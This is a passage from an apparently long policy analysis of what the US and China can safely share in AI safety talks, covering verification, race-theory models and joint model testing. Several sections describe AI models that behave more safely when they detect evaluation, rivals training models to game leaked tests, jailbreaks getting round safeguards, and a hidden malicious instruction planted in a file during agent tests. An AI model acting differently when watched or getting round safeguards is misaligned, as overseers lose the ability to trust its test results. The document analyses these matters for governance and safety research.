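| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
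| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

These grades are expert judgements, which Bucknall and colleagues support with arguments and precedents rather than measurements. None is higher than moderate, which a security official might find too lenient.

Verification mechanisms are technical procedures for checking another party's claim about its AI systems or hardware. Rivals can discuss them with relatively little risk of helping each other, because a verifier usually learns less by confirming a claim than by investigating a system. For example, a verifier might check whether a company trained a model on the dataset it named, rather than try to discover what data it used. The parties can also agree in advance on what the verifier may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed foreign aircraft to photograph their territory only with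 certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents. They are the safest subject to discuss because they mostly set down what everyone already knows, and writing them requires no access to a rival's models. The main danger is political, because countries and companies sometimes push for standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese companies promoted through a UN agency, though they think such abuse is the exception.

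Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software, is riskier because it has so many uses. Computers that two countries bought for safety research could also train a model for cyber-attacks, although partners who shared the machines would have a better chance of noticing this. Software for running tests is much less sensitive. In 2024 safety institutes from several countries used two such programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, in a joint trial.

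Evaluations are difficult to discuss without helping a rival, largely because of elicitation, the techniques that draw the strongest performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. The instruction helped people build models as well as test them, and some developers later put it into their models' standing instructions. A good test of a dangerous ability can also do harm by showing a developer who wants that ability whether the work is succeeding.

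### Is verification as safe as it looks?

The favourable grade for verification fits some projects better than others. If the two countries wanted to check how much computing power each used to train a model, a reliable meter might have to sit inside the chips or next to them, and its designers would need to know the hardware well. Neither country would readily show its chip designs to the other's engineers, since advanced chips are central to their dispute. Bucknall and colleagues point to proposals for meters that would work without details of the chip, which would help if somebody can build them. An inspector who visited a data centre to count chips might also see its security measures against intruders.

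Sabotage is a more serious worry. Anyone who helps to design a verification system can try to hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. That could be worse than having no system, because the other country would be less vigilant. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in public and paying people who find flaws. This remedy is more convincing for software than for chips, because publishing a chip's design does not prove that the factory followed it.

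Rival countries still have good reason to develop verification technology together, because neither would trust a device that the other had built alone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that this technology is well suited to collaboration because every country gains when all of them adopt the same standard. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which Americans and Soviets tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited the size of nuclear tests. A seismometer can estimate the size of an explosion from far away while revealing little about the bomb's design, but it is harder to tell from a distance what a data centre is computing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls it a central research challenge to show whether a country is complying while revealing as little as possible.

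The four areas are also too broad for a single grade. Watermarks that identify AI-generated pictures count as verification, and researchers can work on them without seeing anyone's chips. Evaluation includes basic problems such as how to tell whether a model's training data included the test questions. Two statisticians in Boston and Beijing could study that more safely than two chip engineers could design a meter, even though verification has better grades than evaluation. Asking the four questions about each project makes more sense than approving or rejecting a whole field.

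### Why the nuclear locks were easy to share

Permissive action links, the nuclear locks that the United States shared with the Soviet Union, pass all four tests fairly well. Bucknall and colleagues take the case from *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. The early locks were simple and did not depend on the details of a warhead's circuits, so the Americans could explain them without explaining part of the warhead.

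The same difference exists in AI. A company can describe its rules for copying model weights, such as requiring two people to approve any copy, without saying anything about the model. A monitor that watches for particular patterns inside one model would be harder to describe, because a useful description would have to give some account of what those patterns are and how the model produces them.

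Simple techniques can still be risky to share. Telling a model to "think step by step" is about as simple as a technique can be, and it made models more capable. The locks were easy to share because they were simple and did nothing to make a bomb more powerful, but many AI safety techniques meet only one of these conditions.

### Where the two countries already agree

Even talks on a safe topic can fail if the two sides see it too differently. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground by comparing 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. They collected laws, standards, draft laws, company reports and similar texts in April 2024 and read them line by line in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or method of governance each discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown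 University database.

They called the overlap strong if nearly all the passages on a subject showed the same understanding, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views. Two of the researchers judged each case separately and then discussed it until they agreed. They did not calculate how often they had agreed at first, so readers cannot tell how much the results depend on who judged the cases.

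| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cyber-security | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; registration or licensing; watermarks |
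| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs such as data; liability; pilot schemes |

Despite the moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, the two sides approached chemical risks differently. In the American documents, the risk from chemical and biological weapons depended on how much a model would help someone who already had internet access. CAICT, the Chinese government-linked testing body, included hazardous chemicals in its tests but listed them with gambling and pornography as prohibited content. A model could pass a content test by refusing to name a poison and still help a determined chemist with each step of making one. Two delegations could therefore easily agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run different tests.

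Much has changed since 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, above all President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues found only some evidence of Chinese concern about models escaping control, but China's official safety framework now covers that danger. Anyone planning a meeting should repeat the comparison with current documents before relying on its results.

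Siddiqui and colleagues proposed different forums for different topics. The two governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors. Standards bodies would handle reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, and an industry group that works on labelling AI-generated content would bring in Chinese companies. Unofficial talks would cover newer ideas, such as using AI to evaluate AI.

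It makes sense to leave the subject of the first recommendation, tests for dangerous capabilities, to governments. The recommendation seems to conflict with the grades above, since these tests are among the harder things to share. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), a policy version of the same study, even says that it excluded topics that would be too sensitive. But an official can get the government's permission to disclose something, in which case the disclosure is not a leak. A professor at an unofficial meeting usually cannot get that permission and may not know what is secret.

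Together, the two filters favour some modest subjects. Watermarks are an example, because the work exposes few secrets and both countries want it. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the governments also compare how they deal with AI's effects on society, such as its effects on jobs for young people. Neither government would risk much, but these subjects have little to do with the catastrophes that led scientists to start the dialogues. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

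The agreement among these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum co-led both the document comparison and the work on the four risks, and Guest and Williams thank him for helping with their paper.

### A worked example

Suppose an American company finds that its newest, unreleased model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, and its researchers want to warn their Chinese colleagues. The table grades five levels of detail they could share against the four risks. The grades are illustrative, because Bucknall and colleagues did not grade this case.

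| What the researchers share | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This happens" in some models | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| A way to measure it, with scores for released models | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| The training step that caused it, and a remedy | Moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Minimal |
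| The company's private tests | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Moderate, if they cover weapons or cyber-attacks | Moderate |
| The unreleased model's scores | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | High | Minimal |

It is already public knowledge in both China and the United States that some AI models behave more safely when they can tell they are being tested. In *Evaluation Faking*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful requests with and without signs of a test. On one set of requests, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 gave safe answers 55% of the time without such signs and 100% of the time when its instructions described the evaluation in full. The rate for the American model Llama 3.3 rose only from 5% to 10%.

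Repeating that the problem exists would therefore give nothing away, but it would not help much either. Researchers still disagree about when it matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Scientists have to compare methods to settle such questions.

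Rival countries don't need access to anyone's secret models to study whether AI can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a published method, with code and data. Two of the researchers work at Britain's AI Security Institute. The team collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

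A Chinese laboratory could run the same procedure on its own models and publish the results. It would have to choose its questions carefully, because Li and colleagues found that questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another. Choosing questions is a kind of elicitation, but the ability it elicits is recognising a test, which would be of little use in a weapon. Much of this research can be done on open models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), for example, describes eight experiments on 37 of them.

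The difficulty begins when the American researchers explain why their model behaves this way. Li and colleagues cite evidence that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed during training that aimed only to make it more capable. If the new model's fault has a similar origin, explaining the cause would also reveal how the company improved the model. A remedy might be easier to share. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The company could safely explain that general idea, but sharing the exact adjustment for its own model would reveal something about how that model works.

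Sharing a company's private tests could let a rival sabotage them. A rival that had the questions could train its models to pass, and the tests would then show nothing about how those models behave elsewhere. The rival could cheat this way if the two countries had come to rely on the tests.

The unreleased model's scores describe a safety problem, but they could also indicate how capable the model is, because models tend to get better at recognising tests as they become more capable. Li and colleagues examined model families from three American companies, and the newest model in each family had the highest score. A score of 0.95 would therefore suggest to Chinese listeners that the company had a model considerably stronger than those it had released. The table counts this as an exposed secret because it is a clear case of the unintended capabilities disclosure that Guest and Williams describe.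 The four risks do not cover it very well, though, because Bucknall and colleagues define the exposure of secrets mainly in terms of technologies other than AI.

Listeners could easily misread such a number. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that developers' reports use different measures. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in how test-like the models rated real records depended on which model had produced the records. The Chinese researchers would need to know the method to interpret the score, and knowing it would let them learn more from the score.

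The company could also give a warning without the score. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Other developers can learn from such a warning that a standard test may have stopped working, and they learn much less about the model's strength than they would from a score.

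Governments might even want to exchange the scores. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that major powers tell each other where their large data centres are and keep each other informed about their internal AI capabilities. This would help each judge whether another was close to building something catastrophically dangerous. Each would also need to know that the others' results were genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes confirming this among its three main goals for verification, partly because scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety had raised it in Venice.

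## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Scores for unreleased models would show each government how far the other had got, and researchers disagree about whether that would make a race safer. Those who favour openness worry that governments will overestimate a rival's progress if they cannot see it. The United States hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. Other researchers worry that two countries that learn they are almost level may each decide to skip a few safety tests to win the race.

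Guest and Williams list faster racing among the possible harms of disclosing capabilities unintentionally, but they call the effect unclear because two formal models gave different results. The models are nearly identical, so the assumption that separates them can be found.

### A race that the best score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

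A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so it can overcome most gaps in capability when µ is small but fewer when µ is large.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would gain by changing alone, under three conditions. With two teams, the safety levels are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

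- No information (nobody knows any team's capability, even their own): both teams choose s = µ / 2e.
- Private information (each team knows only its own capability): a team chooses s = c / (e + 1).
- Public information (everyone knows both capabilities): the stronger team chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead in capability.

Suppose µ is 2 and e is 1, and team A has a capability of 1.5.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
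|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if team B has 1.3 | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| Chance of disaster if team B has 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible capabilities | 0% | 33% | 42% |

With private information, A cannot see B's capability, so it chooses a safety level of 0.75 whatever that capability is. With public information, if B's capability is 1.3, A knows that B could reach a score of 1.3 by abandoning safety. B would lose nothing by doing so, since at full enmity it regards A's victory as a disaster anyway, so A cuts its own safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. If B's capability is only 0.3, A can take every precaution and still win. Public information therefore makes the race safer when the gap in capability is wide and more dangerous when it is narrow, and with these numbers the harm outweighs the benefit on average.

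Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but under their formulas, keeping it from rivals is not always safer than sharing it. If µ and e are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Teams that cannot see their rivals take risks when they know they are weak, and when µ is this low every team is weak. Having no information is always safest, but that is hardly possible any more. In 2013 nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build, but developers can now test their own models, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

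### What changes when luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep almost all of this but apply it to two states and add luck. Research is unpredictable, so the weaker side sometimes gets there first. If a state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. As m grows, the side with the better score becomes certain to win, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

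That assumption produces the different result, as we can see when two states are equally capable, know it, and have an enmity of 1. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount, and winning is worth s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those victories are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = 2/m, again up to a maximum of 1.

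| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.2 ahead | Safety chosen by equal rivals | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2 | 80% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 0 | 100% |

When luck matters a lot, skipping a test helps a state so little that even equal rivals stay safe. Openness then no longer has its worst effect, but it still gives a state that can see it is far behind less reason to gamble. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous just above it. The harm from openness can be small, however. With the same µ and enmity but no luck, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give about a 49% chance of disaster whether information is public or private.

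Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers do not know which approach will work, and high when a technology refines an existing one. They wrote in 2023, when they could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Developers have since become better at turning computing power and data into more capable models, which suggests that m has risen. But a country that finished a few months late might still gain most of the benefits, particularly if it could copy or steal the winner's methods. In the model, that would mean low enmity, which makes every kind of race safer.

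### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and expected it to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the Americans built their own as fast as they could. By 1961, when they learned the real numbers, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented this race.

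The Soviet satellite Sputnik had the opposite effect. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and was in no hurry, but after the launch in October 1957 it gave priority to its own delayed satellite project. It put a satellite into orbit four months later.

These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are weak evidence about which is stronger, because the researchers chose them to illustrate the model. The missile case also partly contradicts the model. After the Americans discovered that they were ahead, they continued the build-up that their exaggerated fear had started, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The danger in that case came mainly from the size of the arsenals, whereas the model is about accidents caused by cutting corners.

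A wide gap does not always make the weaker side more cautious, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a wider gap reduced the risk when enmity was low but increased it when enmity was high.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In both of the main models, each side chooses its safety level once. Real developers can watch each other and adjust, so openness also lets them catch anyone who breaks an agreement to slow down.

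In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses so that safety research can catch up. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

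Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it releases a model. The longer the delay before release, the bigger the lead a firm can secretly build before its rival responds, so restraint becomes harder to sustain. They wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their argument supports openness about unreleased models in particular, since a country could break a promise to slow down without releasing anything.

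In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The unsafe move paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players chose it more often when their rival had just done so. They also seemed to choose it more often when they were behind, but this result was borderline despite the paper's title, reaching statistical significance in one version of the full analysis but not in another.

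Both findings came from exploratory analysis, after the experiment's two planned hypotheses had failed. The players could see each other's moves throughout, so the experiment did not compare openness with secrecy. It does suggest that people care about how safely a rival behaves as well as how far ahead it is.

### Countries are not single players

Guest and Williams point out that the race models treat each developer as a single actor with consistent goals. Countries fit that description even less well than companies do. In the United States, companies compete with each other as well as with China. They also decide how much testing to do before a release, so a president who learned that the race was close could not simply choose a new value of s.

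The result changes if each company, rather than each country, counts as a team. With five teams, µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a 60% chance of disaster with no information and about 67% with either private or public information. The race is much more dangerous than with two teams, and keeping information private no longer makes it much safer than sharing it.

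The basic models also assume that only the winner's safety matters, but a company that is behind can still release a dangerous model or have an accident while testing one. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. Each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful. In the no-information condition, fully hostile states may choose as little as half the safety they would in the basic models.

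### How well each side knows the other's position

Developers already publish research and present it at conferences, and anyone can compare released models on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Telling a rival how well a released model performs will therefore rarely change the race. But outsiders have little reliable information about unreleased models. Benchmarks also often miss important abilities, as *The Closing Window* notes, so even an honest exchange of scores would not give rivals the perfect knowledge that the public-information condition assumes.

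A dishonest or careless exchange could make a race more dangerous. Guest and Williams warn that people at unofficial meetings may hint at secret projects with impressive abilities, and that listeners cannot easily check such claims during a conversation. Khrushchev's exaggerations about Soviet missiles show how dangerous such claims can be. Guest and Williams suggest debriefing participants afterwards to find out whether they have formed a distorted picture of the rival's progress.

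It is hard to tell how far the two countries misjudge each other now, because both what each government believes and what the other country's laboratories have are secret. For example, outsiders cannot easily check Chris McGuire's May 2026 estimate that America led by eight months against unreleased models. Guest and Williams suspect that governments tend to overestimate their rivals because security agencies plan for the worst. But they also note that ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments, and that people sometimes call AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, China's "Sputnik moment".

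Rivals may misjudge each other's aims more than their abilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not appear to be racing to build superintelligence, at least in public, although many Americans believe it is. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked actors are almost entirely responsible for creating and spreading this story. Some of them probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. The evidence covers only what China says and does openly, so a secret programme remains possible. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States already is.

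If they are right, exchanging scores would correct misjudgments of a rival's progress but not the mistaken belief that the rival is racing. An American official who thinks China is racing would probably treat a high Chinese score as proof that it is, and a low one as a reason to hurry while the United States is still ahead.

### Sharing progress and sharing dangers

To judge whether sharing progress is safe, the organiser of a dialogue would need to know how close and how decisive the race is, and how much each country fears losing. Organisers do not know these things, and participants cannot take back what they have disclosed. That is a good reason to keep the abilities of unreleased models off the agenda of an unofficial meeting.

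The case for sharing information about dangers depends much less on who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states regard a disaster as more costly, the race becomes safer or at least no more dangerous, whatever the states know about each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher risk of disaster and faster safety research both make pacing more likely. In both models the players already understand the danger, so neither proves that warning a rival would have the same effect. But it is reasonable to infer that a developer who learns of a real danger will have more reason to be careful. By the same reasoning, evidence that a feared danger was small could encourage both sides to speed up.

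Organisers can also ask participants to describe their precautions. A Chinese company could explain which tests it runs before a release without giving its scores. That could ease American fears that it is skipping the tests, although sceptics would want some evidence that it runs them.

Governments have better reasons to exchange information about progress, particularly if they have agreed to slow down and can check what they are told. Knowing who is behind may also help them reach a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* presents another formal model, in which the side that is behind sometimes agrees not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries. Scientists at an unofficial meeting cannot offer such a deal, but they can use published results to correct anyone there who greatly overstates what a rival's released models can do.

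## Whether rivals can test AI models together

People find a test result easier to believe when they helped to produce it. If a Chinese company announced that its new model could not help anyone make a nerve agent, American officials would have little reason to believe it. They might if American chemists had written half the questions and read all the answers. So far, the two governments have gone no further than saying they expect to compare their testing methods, which is a much smaller step.

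Testers usually give a model questions or scenarios and study its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). When two countries test a model together, they also have to agree on what danger to look for, how hard to push the model, who gets access to it, how to score its answers and what to publish, and each of these decisions reveals information.

### What each step reveals

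Suppose the two countries want to know whether a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon. They first need to define the danger. They could share a vague definition, such as "serious help", without risk, but each side could then run a different test. A precise definition might list the steps at which amateurs usually fail and set a limit on help with each. An amateur would find that list useful, and a rival would learn from it where the other government's experts think the main obstacles lie.

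The questions are more sensitive. Scale AI, an American company, developed a test called DualChem with the US testing body CAISI. The government has recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about 30 leading models generally answered half of them correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn tests that circulate widely, which makes their scores meaningless. But a foreign partner would need to see some of the questions to judge their quality.

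The partners also need to agree on elicitation, or how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. A tester who writes careful instructions and allows many attempts will get a higher score than one who asks each question once. To compare results, the two teams have to share their instructions, tools and number of attempts, which is risky if the ability being tested is dangerous.

Access to the model is simple if its weights are public. With a closed model, the developer can let testers send questions to its servers or can hand over the weights, which means handing over the model. Even letting testers send questions is risky for the developer, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese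 companies of doing this on a large scale, and that China called the accusation groundless. A safety test needs far fewer answers than a distillation campaign, but after that accusation an American company may be suspicious of any Chinese request for access. Testers also take a risk, because the developer can read every question sent to its servers.

The marking scheme for a weapons test is as sensitive as its questions, and even harmless tests raise disputes about what counts as safe behaviour. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent passed if it refused a malicious request. If the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, an agent that refused the whole task failed, though another team could reasonably have called that refusal safe.

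Finally, the partners need a rule for publishing results. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that testers explain their aims and methods openly but withhold weapons and cyber-attack data and details of how to get past a model's safeguards, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Rivals would also have to decide whether the developer gets time to fix a fault before publication, and whether one side may publish a result that embarrasses the other.

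Biological, nuclear and cyber tests are the hardest to run jointly because they involve secrets at nearly every step. An expert on nuclear weapons can hardly write a probing question about them without drawing on knowledge that the law forbids sharing. Much of the relevant biology is public but scattered, and a good test gathers the important parts in one place. A realistic hacking test may use an unfixed software flaw, which the other government's hackers could exploit the same day. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testers can avoid these problems by choosing other subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, but such tests would leave out the dangers that worry governments most.

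### What allied institutes have done

The United States and Britain have gone furthest in testing models together. In 2024 their AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. But both companies agreed to the tests, and the two governments have shared far more sensitive secrets for decades, so this is weak evidence of what rivals could do.

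A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has worked on less sensitive tests. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It has published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Subjects | Who ran the models |
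|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics; reading comprehension; questions in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking (Mistral Large only) | Singapore, Australia and Japan for safeguards; Britain for hacking |
| July 2025 | Four models whose names the network withheld | Agents that leak data or commit fraud, in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, France and South Korea for leaks and fraud; Britain, Australia and the EU for hacking |

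The first exercise showed that testers acting in good faith can get different results from the same test. All three institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics test, but it scored 89.9% in Singapore's run and around 95% in the other two. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the teams found the cause only after sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. They had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different software to extract its final answers. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%, close to the American result of 96.4%.

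The American team scored the model at 82.7% on reading comprehension, and the British team scored it at 73.3%. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, so neither figure was a mistake. If American and Chinese testers had reached such different scores for a dangerous ability, each side might have accused the other of manipulating the result.

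For the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 questions to test whether models' safeguards still worked in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the safeguards were usually slightly weaker, though within about 10–15% of the English results. The testers used another AI model to mark the answers, then had native speakers check the marking. The speakers found errors that the overall scores had hidden, especially in Telugu and Farsi, and sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer.

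In the same exercise, Britain ran a hacking test that France had developed for its own use. Few governments would give a rival a test like that. It had 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on their instructions beforehand and used a single program, Britain's Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the results quicker to review.

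The third exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks. They did much worse than the chat models in the second exercise. In their best languages, the two models behaved safely in about 57% and 35% of cases, compared with a best result of about 99% in the second exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that this comparison is only rough because the models and topics were different. The two AI markers disagreed with human markers in 23% and 28% of cases. In the hacking tests, the models ran into faults in the testing environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low.

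The United States did not take part in the network's third exercise, and the network has not published another since, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Some members have continued testing in smaller groups. Singapore and South Korea tested agents on 12 everyday office and customer service tasks, and Singapore AISI reports that the agents could finish a task correctly and still mishandle private data. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good testing practice.

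Adan and colleagues also found that the countries that led the exercises ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. There is no record of Canada, a much richer country than Kenya, running a model in any of the three exercises. Allies may be content to let others run the models because it saves money and effort. A Chinese institute probably would not agree to translate questions and mark answers while Americans ran the models, because it could not know whether the answers were genuine.

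### Testing with China and testing China

No Chinese body belongs to the network or took part in any of its exercises. When the members wanted a second set of results in Mandarin, Australia ran the tests.

Chinese and Western experts have agreed on some of what to test. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for studies of how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, with thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also wrote ten principles for managing AI agents, drawing on rules and industry practice in China, the United States and elsewhere.

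The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng Yi in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge, proposes comparing methods first, then developing tests together and attacking models together under controlled conditions. Countries might eventually accept each other's results. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and CAICT contributed to the plan, but no leading American AI company did. The Chinese and US governments have not announced a joint test of any model.

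The US government does test Chinese models on its own. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models with 8%. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which no Chinese partner would have accepted as a safety test. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

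The weak safeguards could still be real. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a separate evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. The article treats this result as a reason to talk to China. A Chinese developer could also learn from such a finding if the testers gave enough detail to reproduce it.

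In a joint test, both sides would choose the questions before seeing any results, use them on models from both countries, and be able to rerun everything. The developer would hear about a fault before the public did. CAISI could meet some of these conditions with little effort, for example by letting a Chinese laboratory repeat its harmless tests on the same public models. But in June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, which makes even this less likely.

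Equal terms would be hard to arrange because the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones are closed. American testers can download a Chinese model, retrain it and examine its internal workings without permission, but Chinese testers cannot do that with the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic. An agreement to test each other's public models would expose Chinese companies to much closer scrutiny, unless it covered only models that both sides could download or gave both sides the same limited access.

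Companies in the same country also find it difficult to test models together. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, each using its own tests. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. They share a language and a legal system, and neither has to worry that the other works for a hostile army.

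### Ways to test without showing everything

The software that runs a test is the easiest thing to share. Anyone can read the code of Inspect or its Singaporean counterpart, Moonshot, and check that it does what it should. A country can use either program without revealing its test questions or its models. However, testers using the same software can still get different results if they choose different instructions and limits.

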